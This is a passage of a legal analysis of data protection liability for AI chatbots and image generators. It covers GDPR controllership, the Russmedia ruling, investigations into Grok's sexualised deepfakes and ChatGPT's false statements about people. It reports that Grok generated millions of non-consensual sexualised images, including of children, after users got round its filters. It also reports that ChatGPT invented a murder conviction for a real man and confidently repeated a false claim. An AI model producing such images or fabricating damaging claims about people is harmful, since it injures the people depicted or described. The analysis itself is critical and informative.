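The GDPR defines a controller as whoever determines the purposes and means of processing, "alone or jointly with others". A processor handles data on a controller's behalf, as a payroll company does for an employer. Joint controllers need not make decisions together or carry equal responsibility, but the data subject can exercise her rights against any of them. If several are responsible for the same damage, she can claim full compensation from one, who can then recover a share from the others. Showing that the user is a controller would therefore not relieve the company of responsibility.

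Google tried a similar defence in *Google Spain SL v Agencia Española de Protección de Datos* (2014). It argued that its search engine processed everything on the web without picking out personal data, and that it neither knew about nor controlled the data on other people's pages. The CJEU replied that Google determined the purposes and means of finding, indexing and ranking those pages. This activity was separate from publishing the pages and added to the effects of publication, because anyone who searched for a person's name could get a structured overview of that person's life. Google would remain responsible even if publishers' ability to tell search engines to leave a page out gave them a share in determining the means.

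In that case, too, a user started the process by typing a name, but the Court did not shift responsibility from Google to the user. The argument for treating a chatbot company as a controller is stronger, because a chatbot composes its own statements. However, the judgment also limited search engines' duties, and the Court later applied that limit in *GC and Others*. By the same reasoning, a chatbot company could be a controller without having to prevent every false sentence.

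Companies often try to assign responsibility through their terms of use. OpenAI's terms made users responsible for what they typed into ChatGPT. The EDPB's *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024), from the group set up to coordinate national inquiries into the chatbot, rejected this approach. Responsibility for complying with the GDPR "should not be transferred to data subjects" through such a clause (quoted in Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB*). A company that opens a chatbot to the public has to expect people to enter personal data, so OpenAI could not use a prohibition in its terms as an excuse.

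These views were preliminary and mainly concerned users as data subjects. But the principle applies even more clearly to the teacher, who never accepted OpenAI's terms. The company may have a claim under those terms against a user who breaks them, but they can't take away the teacher's rights against the company.

### Russmedia and the hosting exemption

In August 2018 someone placed an advertisement on publi24.ro, a Romanian online marketplace, that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia, which owns the site, removed the advertisement within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it. According to the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025), a first court awarded her 7,000 euros, and a second overturned the award because Russmedia merely hosted what its users published. A third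 court asked the CJEU for guidance.

On 2 December 2025, the CJEU held that Russmedia was a controller of the personal data in the advertisement, jointly with the anonymous user. It also held that EU law's hosting exemption could not relieve Russmedia of its duties under the GDPR, although the company had seemed a good candidate for the exemption. The exemption has long protected companies that store users' material from liability for illegal content they don't know about, as long as they remove it promptly once they learn of it.

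The CJEU's *Monthly Case-Law Digest* (2026) sets out the reasoning. Russmedia had purposes of its own, since its terms reserved the right to use, copy, modify and pass on anything users published, without having to give a reason. It also helped to determine the means, because it provided the marketplace, decided how and for how long advertisements appeared, and organised them under headings. Russmedia had no part in the user's malicious aim, but it made that aim easier to achieve by accepting anonymous advertisements. It could not escape responsibility by arguing that someone else had written the content.

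The Court then held that a marketplace must identify advertisements containing sensitive data, like the claims in this one, before publishing them and check that the advertiser is the person described. If the advertiser is someone else, the marketplace must refuse the advertisement unless the person described has given explicit consent or another exception applies. It must also take measures to stop other sites from copying such advertisements.

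Lawyers disagree about how widely the ruling applies. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) thinks that a platform can be a joint controller of any personal data its users post, sensitive or not, if it exerts enough control over that data. A commentary on LexBlog is more cautious, because the case involved a severe breach of privacy and particularly sensitive data. Woods (2025) points out in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity* that many platforms have similarly broad terms, allow anonymous posting and sell advertising around what users post. The Court seems to have listed these features as alternatives, so any one might be enough, but it did not say so.

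Woods also raises a problem with the hosting exemption. The Court relied partly on a clause that kept data protection out of the old e-Commerce Directive. The exemption has since moved to the Digital Services Act, which says only that it applies "without prejudice" to the GDPR. A platform could argue that this wording broadens the exemption, though it would be odd for a phrase meant to leave the GDPR intact to weaken it. The UK's authority is also investigating Grok, but courts there may consider the ruling and don't have to follow it.

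### A chatbot that replies in public

Anyone on X can tag @Grok in a thread to ask a question or request a picture, and everyone who can see the thread can see the reply. xAI, which operates the account, told the Canadian office that in many ways @Grok "is like any other user account on X". The comparison does not help xAI much, because the user who placed the advertisement in *Russmedia* was also a controller. If @Grok is a user account, xAI is in that user's position. X is in the position of the marketplace, since it displays and ranks the replies and earns money from advertising. The person who wrote the prompt is a third participant, with no counterpart in *Russmedia*.

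xAI is also closer to the content than Russmedia was. The marketplace published words and photographs that a user had supplied, whereas Grok writes the words or generates the picture. The hosting exemption covers information that a user provides, and a picture made by Grok hardly fits that description even if the user provided the original photograph. xAI would therefore probably have lost the exemption without *Russmedia*. The ruling matters more for X, which can argue that it only hosts what another company's account has posted.

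The duties fit Grok less well. The checks before publication in *Russmedia* concerned sensitive data, so they would apply to a sexualised picture of the teacher but not to a false claim that she is always late for work. An invented conviction comes under a separate article of the GDPR, on criminal data, which the Court did not consider. Checking identity would also be harder, because a marketplace can ask advertisers who they are, while xAI would have to establish whether the person typing the prompt is the woman in the photograph. However, xAI's software already processes every prompt and output before anything appears, so xAI is better placed than a marketplace to screen content.

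A Dutch court has applied similar reasoning to Grok. Offlimits, an organisation that fights online sexual abuse, asked the Amsterdam court to stop Grok from undressing people in photographs. In March 2026 the court rejected xAI's argument that the users who wrote the prompts were liable, according to Tech Policy Press' *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-Generated Sexual Abuse Content*. The court held that xAI controlled Grok's functions and was therefore the right party to prevent unlawful images, whether or not users were also liable. It treated both xAI and X's Irish company, which runs the platform in Europe, as controllers. The ruling was preliminary, and Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026) described it as one of the first times a judge had considered xAI's responsibility for such tools.

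The Amsterdam case was about images, but German courts have reached similar results for text under other laws. In August 2025 @Grok posted in a public thread that the campaign group Campact received a large share of its money from the federal government. This was false, and Hamburg's regional court ordered xAI to stop spreading it. Campact is an association, not a living person, so it relied on German personality rights law, according to Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)*. In May 2026 a Munich court held Google directly responsible for false claims about two publishers in its AI-generated search summaries, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*. Neither court decided who is a controller, but both attributed a model's sentences to the company that ran it. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* is more cautious,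 predicting that European rules will settle on "managed responsibility rather than publisher-style liability".

### Four arrangements

A company's responsibility depends largely on what it still does after training the model, which differs across four common arrangements. In one, a business's software sends requests to a model on the developer's computers through an application programming interface (API). In another, the developer publishes the model's weights for anyone to download.

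| Arrangement | Who runs the model | Who receives the prompt | Who can block an output |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, used directly | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| @Grok in a thread on X | xAI | xAI, X and readers of the thread | xAI before posting, X by removing the post |
| A business's own product, built on a model through an API | Usually the developer | The business and the developer | Both companies |
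| Downloaded weights on a private computer | The user | Nobody else | Only the user |

The simplest case is a private person using ChatGPT. OpenAI decides how the model works and which answers to filter, and it trains on people's conversations unless they opt out, so it has purposes of its own, as Russmedia did. With business versions, OpenAI does not train on customers' data by default, and its standard contract describes it as their processor. If the headteacher uses such a version to assess staff, the school is the controller of the information she enters. But if the model adds a false detail about the teacher from its weights, it is much less convincing to call OpenAI a mere processor, because the school did not ask for that detail and OpenAI trained the model for its own purposes.

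Responsibility for a picture on X depends partly on how it gets onto the platform. When @Grok replies in a thread, xAI publishes the picture. According to the translated Amsterdam ruling published by Offlimits, the "Edit image" button instead takes the user to Grok's own website or app. The user then decides whether to share the result on X. If they do, xAI is still responsible for generating the picture, but the user publishes it, and X is in almost exactly the same position as Russmedia.

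**The API** adds another company between the developer and the teacher. Suppose a firm sells schools a tool that summarises what is publicly known about job applicants. The firm chose that purpose, so it is very probably a controller, perhaps jointly with the schools. In *Fashion ID* (2019), the CJEU held that an online clothes shop with a Facebook "Like" button was a joint controller for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with it afterwards. By the same logic, the firm is responsible for sending the teacher's name to the model and presenting the answer to schools, but not for how the developer trained the model.

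The firm can't simply blame the model for errors, though. In a German case under unfair competition law, reported by the law firm CMS, a business's chatbot gave its managing directors specialist titles they did not have. The court held that the business would be responsible even if it had programmed the chatbot with only correct data, but it allowed an appeal because the legal questions were new.

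The teacher's practical difficulty is finding the right company. She may not know which model the tool uses, and the firm behind the tool can block her name there but not in the hundreds of other products built on the same model. The Canadian investigation of OpenAI doesn't help her much, because the four offices excluded API customers from its scope.

Most of the arguments against the companies fail when the user runs downloaded weights. Suppose the neighbour installs Stable Diffusion on his own computer and uses it to turn a holiday photograph of the teacher into a nude. The developer built the model but doesn't host it, collect the photograph or receive the resulting picture. It remains responsible for any personal data it used in training and, if the weights themselves contain personal data, for distributing them. Neither responsibility has much to do with this picture, because the photograph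 came from the neighbour. The GDPR's preamble says only that makers of products should be "encouraged" to design them with data protection in mind.

One possible way to hold the developer responsible is to treat it as a joint controller. In *Jehovan todistajat* (2018), the CJEU held that a religious community could be a joint controller of the notes its members took while preaching from door to door, even if it never had access to them, because it organised and encouraged the preaching. Someone who adapts a model specifically to undress people in images and publishes it for that use might also help determine the purpose of the processing. It would be hard to say the same of a company that releases a general image model and forbids such use.

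### What remains of the user's liability

If the neighbour keeps the picture to himself, the household exemption probably covers him, and nobody is accountable to the teacher for it under data protection law. Criminal law may still apply. For example, a 2025 statute made it an offence in England and Wales to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent.

Under *Lindqvist*, a user who posts a generated picture of a real person publicly in the EU loses the household exemption and becomes a controller, even if he made the picture on his own computer. The platform may also become a controller under *Russmedia*. The same applies if he asks @Grok for the picture in an open thread, since he intends the result to be public. The user may be hard to identify or unable to pay, so the pictured person's right to claim full compensation from a joint controller is valuable.

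Canada's federal law is more lenient towards a man who posts a deepfake out of spite. PIPEDA covers commercial activity, so he usually falls outside it even when the post is public. He may still face other consequences. X Corp. told the federal office that it had suspended accounts for repeated or egregious violations and reported some to the police, and Samra notes that several provinces now let victims of intimate image abuse sue.

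## Consent and lawful purpose: the investigations into Grok's images

A company that is accountable for an output also needs a legal justification for producing it. Canadian law generally requires consent and an appropriate purpose, and the GDPR requires one of six lawful bases. Grok's sexualised images have become the main test of these rules, partly because X Corp. and xAI never claimed that the people pictured had consented.

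### How the images spread

xAI released Grok in November 2023, and for its first nine months the chatbot made no pictures. The version built into X gained image generation in August 2024, using another company's model, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada. In December 2024 xAI substituted a model of its own, Aurora, and extended the feature to Grok's separate app and website. From March 2025 X users could tag the @Grok account and ask for a picture, and about a month later they could also ask it to alter one. Grok Imagine replaced Aurora that July.

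A picture made in the app or in the Grok chat window on X stays with the user unless they share it, but pictures that @Grok makes appear in the public thread.

xAI introduced the "Edit Image" button on 23 and 24 December 2025, and within days users were getting round the filters to make sexualised deepfakes of women and children. The companies told the Canadian office that they learned of this on 28 December. On the same day the @Grok account apologised for a sexualised image of two young girls, and it later admitted "lapses in safeguards", as Fatimah reported in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (2026). A model writes @Grok's posts, so they are poor evidence of what xAI's staff knew or were doing.

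The largest increase came after 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. @Grok had produced 311,762 images in the previous nine days, which included the button's launch. It produced more than 4.4 million in the next nine, according to Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. The Canadian office linked the harm to the button, but the button sent users to Grok's website, not to @Grok. Musk's publicity and the public replies therefore seem to have mattered more than the button.

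On 8 January 2026 the companies restricted @Grok's image generation to paying subscribers and blocked it from answering requests for sexualised deepfakes. xAI told the Canadian office that it extended the block to other versions of Grok on 14 January. But on 22 January Conger and colleagues reported that the app and website still let users generate sexual content in private. Both accounts could be true if that content showed no identifiable people. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found sexualised deepfakes still on the platform.

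### Counting the images

Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, found that @Grok posted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January. The other leading websites for such material averaged 79 an hour, according to The Star's *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026).

Conger and colleagues, writing for The New York Times, ran 525,000 of @Grok's images through two AI models, one to look for women and the other to judge whether the image was sexual. The newspaper then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit group, estimated the total number of sexualised images from a random sample of 20,000. It classed 12,995 of the sample as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

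| Estimate by | Period | What it counted | Result | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours, 5–6 January | Sexually suggestive or undressed images | About 160,000 | 6,700 |
| The New York Times | 9 days, 31 December–8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 1.8 million of 4.4 million (41%) | 8,300 |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 11 days, 29 December–8 January | Sexualised images of men, women and children | About 3 million of 4.6 million (65%) | 11,400 |

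At Oh's hourly rate, Grok would have produced 6,700 × 24 × 9 = 1.45 million images in nine days. That is a fifth below the newspaper's figure, which is quite close given that Oh's count covered a single day.

The estimates of 1.8 million and 3 million differ mostly because the newspaper and the Center used different definitions. The newspaper counted only women and tried to err on the low side, while the Center included men and children and counted anyone in underwear or swimwear. The Center's longer period explains only about 140,000 of the 1.2 million difference, since applying its 65 per cent to the newspaper's 4.4 million images gives 2.86 million.

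AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in minimal clothing in 53 per cent of more than 20,000 images, and 81 per cent of those people appeared to be women. Multiplying the two gives 43 per cent, close to the newspaper's 41 per cent, although AI Forensics' sample ended on 1 January.

The Center's figure of more than 23,000 images of children is less certain, because it is based on 101 images in the sample. With sampling error alone, the true number could be between about 19,000 and 28,000, and guessing ages in generated pictures adds error.

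None of the counts measures how many pictures lacked consent. Some users may have asked for pictures of themselves or of invented people, so the totals probably overstate the number of non-consensual deepfakes on X. The totals also exclude pictures that users made privately in the app.

The Canadian commissioner adopted none of the estimates. The companies did not deny that the images existed, and this was enough for the Office, because even one image made without consent breaks the consent rule. X Corp. said that it had removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada, while xAI said it had no reliable way to count images from the standalone app. The Office later cited the reported "millions" as proof that the safeguards had failed, but even the lowest estimate would support that conclusion.

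### Why Canadian law required express consent

Under PIPEDA, consent can sometimes be implied, for example when a customer gives a shop an address for a delivery. The Office held that sexualised deepfakes need express consent. Its guidelines set out three tests, any one of which is enough to require express consent, and the Office found that the deepfakes met all three.

The first is sensitivity. The Office generally treats information about someone's sex life as sensitive, and young people's information as especially so. It reasoned that these deepfakes disclose deeply personal physical characteristics, but that is a little odd because the model invented the body. A better reason to treat the images as sensitive is that viewers may believe they are real, or may treat the woman differently even if they don't.

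The second test is what people would reasonably expect. Someone who shares a holiday photograph with friends doesn't expect a stranger to turn it into pornography, and the person pictured may not be the one who posted it. The third is the risk of significant harm. The Office listed damage to reputation, psychological harm, lost jobs and sextortion (blackmail with sexual images).

The companies had no process for obtaining consent. They said that obtaining it was the users' responsibility, and once the Office rejected that defence, the finding of a breach followed almost automatically. The companies could hardly have relied on X's terms of service instead. Under PIPEDA, consent is valid only if the person could reasonably be expected to understand the nature, purpose and consequences of what they are agreeing to, and few people who open a social media account expect Grok to generate images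 of them.

### Whether the purpose was appropriate

The companies also had to satisfy the appropriate-purpose rule in subsection 5(3). The Office applied four factors from *Turner v. Telus Communications*, a Federal Court case: sensitivity, legitimate need, less invasive methods and proportionality.

Sensitivity counted against the companies for the reasons above. On legitimate need, the companies said they had never intended to produce sexualised deepfakes of real people. The Office accepted that they both had a genuine business interest in an image tool, but not in one that allows such pictures without consent.

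This is the most debatable step in the decision. Subsection 5(3) is about purposes, but a tool can make pictures that nobody at the company wanted. The Office asked whether it was appropriate to run an image service "capable of" producing sexualised deepfakes. Taken literally, that test would rule out nearly every image model, since most could produce such images if their safeguards failed. But accepting the companies' own description of their purpose would make the test useless, because any business can describe its purpose broadly enough to sound harmless. The decision makes most sense if a company's purposes include the misuse it could foresee and did little to prevent. The rest of the Office's reasoning, which is mostly about safeguards, fits that reading.

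On less invasive methods, the Office found that the companies could have built strong safeguards before launch and still offered an image editor at comparable cost. It gave no cost figures and made no comparison with rival products. The best evidence for the finding is the fall in images of people in minimal clothing after the new restrictions on @Grok in January. AI Forensics found minimal clothing in over half of its first sample, but in close to 10 per cent of the images it sampled on 13 and 14 January, after the restrictions. Some of that fall may have come from limiting the feature to subscribers. Still, the companies made the change within weeks, under pressure, so they could probably have made it before launch.

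The Office then concluded that the loss of privacy clearly outweighed any benefit to the companies, given the severity of the harm, the lack of any consent process and the weakness of the safeguards. It also criticised the companies for taking more than ten days after starting their crisis protocol on 28 December to introduce the first technical restrictions. It recommended that they suspend Grok Imagine until they could show that their safeguards worked, but they declined.

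### What the impact assessments missed

Both companies had written privacy impact assessments. X Corp.'s assessment covered Aurora, the model released in December 2024. The company did not update it for Grok Imagine until March 2026, eight months after that model's launch and well after the scandal. In the update, the company mentioned an incident response protocol without explaining what it involved. It cited the events of December 2025 as evidence that the protocol was effective, but the Office disagreed.

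xAI assessed Grok in general but not the @Grok account. It argued that @Grok involved no new data processing and merely gave users another way to reach existing features. The Office accepted the technical point but said that @Grok still needed its own assessment, because it publishes what it makes. This is surely right. A humiliating picture on one man's phone and the same picture in a public thread may come from identical processing, but the second does far more damage.

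xAI had in fact foreseen the misuse. Its assessment noted that a model could generate photorealistic images for sexual exploitation or blackmail. The remedy, apart from existing safeguards, was to limit how many requests people could make without logging in, so that xAI could trace abusers and shut them out. That might deter a few, but the assessment did not consider what would happen if a large number of users did the same thing at once. It would also have done little about @Grok, since people need an X account to tag it. xAI rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes a "low" risk.

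X made similar omissions in its three annual risk reports under the EU's Digital Services Act. Vergnolle found that none of them mentioned Grok, and that one classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, which would help explain the thin assessments.

PIPEDA does not require such assessments, but the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026), Philippe Dufresne, wants the law to require them for high-risk activities.

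### Lawful bases under the GDPR

Most of the six lawful bases in Article 6 do not apply to what a chatbot generates about a third party. The company has a contract with its user but not with the teacher from the earlier examples, and no law requires it to describe or depict her. That usually leaves consent and legitimate interests.

The legitimate interest can be the company's or someone else's, such as the user's. Whether it outweighs the data subject's rights depends partly on what she could reasonably expect. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB accepted that a company may be able to run a conversational assistant on this basis, and mentioned output filters among the measures that can help the company's case.

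For ordinary text, the result depends on what the answer contains. A voter has a good reason to ask how a minister voted, and the minister can expect the question. A parent may want to know what a child's teacher is qualified to teach, but has a much weaker claim to the teacher's home address, even if it appears on the web. In practice the company has to decide in advance which kinds of answer are acceptable and train or filter the model accordingly.

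The legitimate interests argument fails at more than one point for a sexualised deepfake. A court is unlikely to recognise a user's wish to humiliate someone as a legitimate interest. The company has a legitimate interest in offering an image editor, but it doesn't need to generate images that undress people to offer one. Even if the argument overcame both objections, the interests and rights of the person depicted would outweigh those of the company or the user.

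The principle of purpose limitation is a further obstacle. X received the teacher's holiday photograph to show it to her followers, and sexualising it for a stranger is hardly compatible with that purpose.

Article 9 is stricter. It prohibits processing data about a person's sex life unless one of ten conditions applies. Explicit consent is one of them, but legitimate interests is not. Another condition covers data that the person has "manifestly made public", but the teacher published only a photograph of herself in ordinary clothes, and the model added the naked body.

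An explicit deepfake arguably counts as data about the sex life of the woman it shows, even though the body is invented. In *Russmedia* the CJEU treated a false advertisement for a woman's sexual services as sensitive data, so the picture's falsity should not matter, and an explicit deepfake conveys much the same thing about its subject. It is harder to classify a bikini picture as sensitive data, because an ordinary beach photograph reveals nothing about anyone's sex life. Many of Grok's pictures were of that kind, and the case against them may have to rest on Article 6 and the general duty of fairness.

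Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, took the strict view in a December 2025 measure on deepfakes, which required both a legal basis under Article 6 and one of the conditions in Article 9, as quoted in Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*. Privacy International adds that European authorities saw a problem with biometric data, another category that Article 9 protects. That argument looks weaker, because under the GDPR's preamble a photograph is biometric data only when it is processed by technical means that allow unique identification or authentication, and an image editor can preserve a face without identifying the person.

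The failings described in the Canadian report could themselves breach Articles 25 and 35. Article 25 requires safeguards that take account of the risks, the cost and the available technology. A controller must have them in place from the moment it decides how the processing will work, so adding them only after a scandal is too late. Article 35 also requires the controller to review its impact assessment when the risk changes. xAI's argument that @Grok involved no new processing would be a poor defence, because publishing the results in a thread changes the risk even if the underlying software is the same.

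### The Irish, British and Italian authorities

Ireland's Data Protection Commission describes its inquiry into X's Irish company as large-scale. The four articles it listed do not include Article 9, though the wording leaves room to add it. The Commission may not need Article 9, because if the images had no lawful basis under Article 6, it can find a breach without deciding whether a bikini picture is data about someone's sex life.

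The Irish inquiry concerns pictures created and published on X with Grok's help, and it does not name xAI. The ICO is investigating how both xAI and X's Irish company developed and deployed Grok, so it is better placed to deal with pictures that users made in Grok's own app and never posted. The ICO urgently asked the companies for information in early January, before opening the formal case, and is analysing their legal bases, technical design choices and safeguards. Neither authority had announced a decision by early December 2026.

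In January 2026 the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali publicised its December measure warning users of services such as Grok, ChatGPT and the undressing app Clothoff that making and sharing deepfakes of people without their consent could seriously violate their rights and might be a crime. The measure also reminded providers to build data protection into their products from the start, according to the press summary of the Garante's *Relazione sull'attività 2025*. Because of the household exemption, the data protection part of the warning matters mainly to people who share what they make. The Garante had earlier imposed a provisional restriction on Clothoff's operator.

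In early 2026, privacy regulators in 61 countries also backed enforcement against AI deepfakes in a joint statement on AI-generated imagery. The statement creates no new duties, and each authority still has to find a breach of its own country's law. But it makes it harder for a company to present the Canadian decision as one regulator's unusual view.

### Whether anyone can ask the person in the picture

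Consent is manageable when users upload photographs of themselves. The company can ask for a live selfie and compare it with the upload, though it would then be processing biometric data. It can also let people register in advance. When OpenAI launched its Sora video app in 2025, users could record their face and voice and choose who else could put them in a video. Neither method helps the company get consent from the teacher, who has no account.

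To get a woman's consent, the company would have to identify her, contact her, describe the picture someone wants to make of her, and keep proof that she agreed. She would also need a way to withdraw her consent. No company could do this in the few seconds users expect to wait for a picture, and many women would find the request offensive.

Sites that specialise in undressing people mostly rely on tick-boxes and pop-up warnings in which users confirm that they have consent, according to Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*. His team tested ten of these sites with a photorealistic picture of a person who does not exist. None rejected it because of its content, eight began undressing it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. Since the picture was synthetic, the test can't prove what the sites would do with a photograph of a real woman, but it does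 show that sites went ahead when there was nobody who could have consented.

The Canadian office conceded that verifying consent may be difficult or even impractical for a social network or a freely available chatbot. It did not excuse the companies, because their own choices about what to build and how to release it had created the difficulty. It had previously told pornography sites to make sure that everyone shown in users' uploads had agreed. A company that cannot verify consent, the office said, needs safeguards that effectively prevent the images. In practice, the consent rule therefore bans sexualised deepfakes in general-purpose tools. This will also end some consensual uses, such as an adult performer editing her own pictures, but that loss is small compared with the harm the ban prevents.

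EU legislators reached a similar position in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added a ban on "nudification" tools to the AI Act. The ban covers realistic material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or shows them in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. But a company that offers a general image tool does not have to run a consent process. Under the conditions quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), the ban applies if such images are the tool's intended purpose. It also applies if they are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent them reliably. This is close to what the Canadian office required, but it doesn't stretch the meaning of "purpose" as far. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* announced draft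 guidelines, open for comment until 8 January 2027, that may clarify which safeguards count as adequate.

The ban probably does not cover most of the bikini pictures, because they show neither intimate parts nor explicit acts. The GDPR still applies to them, so the Irish and British decisions will matter even with the ban in force.

Requiring express consent for every picture of a real person would go too far. A father who asks a chatbot to brighten a photograph of the school play can't get permission from everyone on stage. In the EU, the company can rely on legitimate interests for an edit like that. PIPEDA has no equivalent basis, and the Canadian office confined its findings to sexualised deepfakes, so it did not have to decide what makes an ordinary edit lawful. Implied consent might cover a photograph that the person shown posted herself, but it is harder to infer when somebody else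 took the photograph.

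## False statements about people and the duty of accuracy

A company can have a lawful basis for answering a question about a person and still break the law if the answer is wrong. Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and obliges controllers to take "every reasonable step" to fix errors.

The first half of this rule is stricter than the second. On its own, it would make every conviction that a model invents a breach, however careful the company had been. The second half requires only reasonable steps. PIPEDA builds the flexibility into the standard itself by requiring personal information to be as accurate, complete and current as is necessary for its purpose.

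The UK ICO's *Generative AI third call for evidence* (2024) and the joint report on ChatGPT by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its provincial partners agree that the duty of accuracy does not require a model's outputs to be 100 per cent accurate. Whether a company complies therefore depends largely on why its model makes mistakes about people and what the company could do to prevent them.

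### Why models invent facts about little-known people

Models are most likely to make false statements about people whom the training text barely mentions. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives a mathematical reason for this. It considers "arbitrary" facts, such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from other facts, and calibrated models, whose probabilities match how often things occur in the text. After pre-training, such a model will invent arbitrary facts at a rate at least roughly equal to the share of them that appears only once in the training text. If 20 per cent of the birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

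Naturalists use the same idea to estimate how many species they have missed. If many species in a collection turned up only once, there are probably many more that nobody has caught yet. Similarly, if many facts appear only once in the training data, this suggests that many others never appear. A calibrated model has to give some probability to statements missing from the data, but it cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones.

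Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended this result. Three of the four authors work at OpenAI. They compared writing true statements with the easier task of sorting statements into true and false, and used the model's own probabilities to do the sorting. In its simplest form, their result is:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − V/E − δ

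V is the number of valid statements the model could make, E is the number of plausible but false ones, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. For birthdays, V/E is about 1/364, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and δ is usually small after pre-training. If the training text contains nothing about certain people's birthdays, the model can only guess whether a given date is true, so its error rate in judging dates is 1/2. Its error rate in writing them is then at least 2 × 1/2 − 1/364 − δ, which is almost 1, so nearly every birthday it writes for these people will be wrong.

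Kalai and colleagues assumed that all the training text was true, so cleaning the text would not remove these errors. They also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama each gave a wrong title and year for his doctoral dissertation. Kalai is a well-published researcher, so models are unlikely to be more accurate about someone with less written about them, such as a schoolteacher.

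Models are less likely to make false statements about people who appear often in the training text. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for pre-training to produce errors about facts that tend to appear more than once. Models still make such errors, so there must be other causes. *HALoGEN* (2025) sorts false statements by what the training text contained: the correct fact, a wrong or misleading version of it, or neither. Better training data could help if ChatGPT repeated an angry parent's false claim about the teacher, because the error would come from the training text. It would help much less if ChatGPT made up a criminal record for her.

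A finished product need not hallucinate, although the Canadian offices noted that many researchers think hallucinations are inherent in language models. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no false statements, and fine-tuning can teach a model to give that answer when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that models do this too rarely because of how developers grade them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average, which is always more than zero. If a wrong answer lost a point, a guess would earn p − (1 − p) points on average, which is more than zero only when p is above one half.

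Having a model decline to guess could count as a "reasonable step" under the duty of accuracy. A more cautious model will also withhold some correct answers, but that loss seems small when the question is whether a private person has committed a crime.

### Two complaints against OpenAI

The Austrian organisation noyb, which brings data protection complaints on behalf of individuals, has filed two complaints about false statements in ChatGPT's answers. The first, in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT got wrong. A wrong birthday does little damage, but it makes a good test case because no one can dispute the error. OpenAI said it could block the date in answers to certain prompts but could not correct it.

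Austria's data protection authority first tried to settle the case between the parties. It later moved to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which passed it to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025. noyb's case page, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, still listed it as pending about nineteen months after the filing.

The second complaint, which noyb (2025) filed with Norway's data protection authority on 20 March 2025, concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who asked ChatGPT who he was. ChatGPT generated a story in which two boys, aged 7 and 10, had been found dead in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020, and Holmen, their father, was serving 21 years for murdering them and trying to murder his third son. None of this had happened, and nobody had ever accused him of a crime. But according to the complaint, Holmen comes from Trondheim and has three sons, and the age gap in the story was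 close to the real one.

Some of the match could be coincidence, since Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities and many families have three children. Wherever the true details came from, they did harm, because they left no doubt about which Holmen the story was about and made the rest of it easier to believe. Holmen said he was most scared that someone could read the answer and think it was true.

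noyb's legal argument is short. It says that OpenAI should have taken every reasonable step to keep the data accurate, that the answer was false, and that OpenAI therefore broke Article 5(1)(d). The conclusion doesn't follow, because a company can take every reasonable step and still make mistakes. noyb also treats OpenAI's warning that output "may not always be accurate" as an admission that its model cannot comply with the law, which goes too far for the same reason.

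OpenAI's later change to ChatGPT is better evidence. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) reports that ChatGPT stopped calling Holmen a murderer after OpenAI made it search the web when someone asks who a person is. A measure that prevented this particular error therefore existed. The authority could ask why OpenAI had not introduced it earlier, or why ChatGPT answered such questions at all before it could look people up. noyb worries that the false story may remain in OpenAI's systems, because the company trains its models on users' conversations by default.

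noyb asked for an order to delete the output and fine-tune the model, a temporary restriction on processing Holmen's data, and a fine. Ireland's authority now leads on this complaint as well. noyb still listed it as pending in November 2026, twenty months after filing it, and the last entry in its record of the case dates from June 2025.

### What the Canadian investigators found

The four Canadian offices reached a decision in May 2026, but it concerned models that OpenAI had already retired. Between November 2023 and May 2024, their investigators used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the federal office's laboratory as an ordinary user would. In one test, ChatGPT wrongly linked an academic to a research project. When the investigators asked it to confirm the link, it confidently repeated the claim.

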